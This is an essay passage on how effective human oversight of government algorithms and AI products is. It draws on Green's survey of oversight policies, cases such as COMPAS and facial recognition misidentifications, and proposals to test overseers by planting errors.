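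The FTC's draft policy statement has a narrower purpose than this wording suggests. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the draft treats ordinary AI errors separately from deliberate steering, and that one of its main targets is state laws that might lead companies to alter outputs. The draft would not require a company to correct a user who merely assumes a fact-checker exists.

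### When the overseer is the imagined safeguard

Laws like the AI Act rely on a person to catch the system's errors. Green argues that this safeguard can also be imaginary. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He found that most evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies depend on. London police officers, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

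From this, Green also concludes that the policies do harm by creating "a false sense of security". Wisconsin's Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but let judges use it in sentencing because they could disregard it and would see a list of concerns about it. Green thinks these safeguards eased the court's worries without fixing the program. The person overseeing a system may also take the blame for its errors. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

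Defenders of human oversight can reply that an overseer can be useful without being reliable. One who catches a third of the errors is better than none, provided that she doesn't overturn too many correct decisions and that everyone knows she misses the rest. Green himself cites a study of a child-welfare program in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He accepts that better design could improve oversight and calls the size of the possible improvement "an open empirical question".

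But he doubts the problem will go away. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask those same people to judge the predictions. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Even a perfect overseer would not justify a system that violates people's rights.

The point about better predictions applies less to many AI products, because a user can often check a claim without being as capable as the AI. Schwartz did not need to write better briefs than ChatGPT to discover that a case was missing from a legal database. Later experiments fit this distinction fairly well. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, who could check them only against the image and their own judgement. People were less likely to rely on wrong answers when the answers came with sources they could open. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this comparison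 is only suggestive.

The reply does not refute Green's main proposal, which is that a government agency should publicly justify using an algorithm, and show that its overseers can do their job, before adopting it. The agency would run experiments on laypeople first and then on the professionals who will use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve, and the agency would keep monitoring afterwards. Governance practitioners quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* likewise warn that oversight depends on the overseer's "AI literacy, training and authority". An organisation can test all three together by planting errors. If the overseers miss most of the errors even after a correction, the organisation can improve the system, enforce a limit in software or decide not to use the system for that decision.
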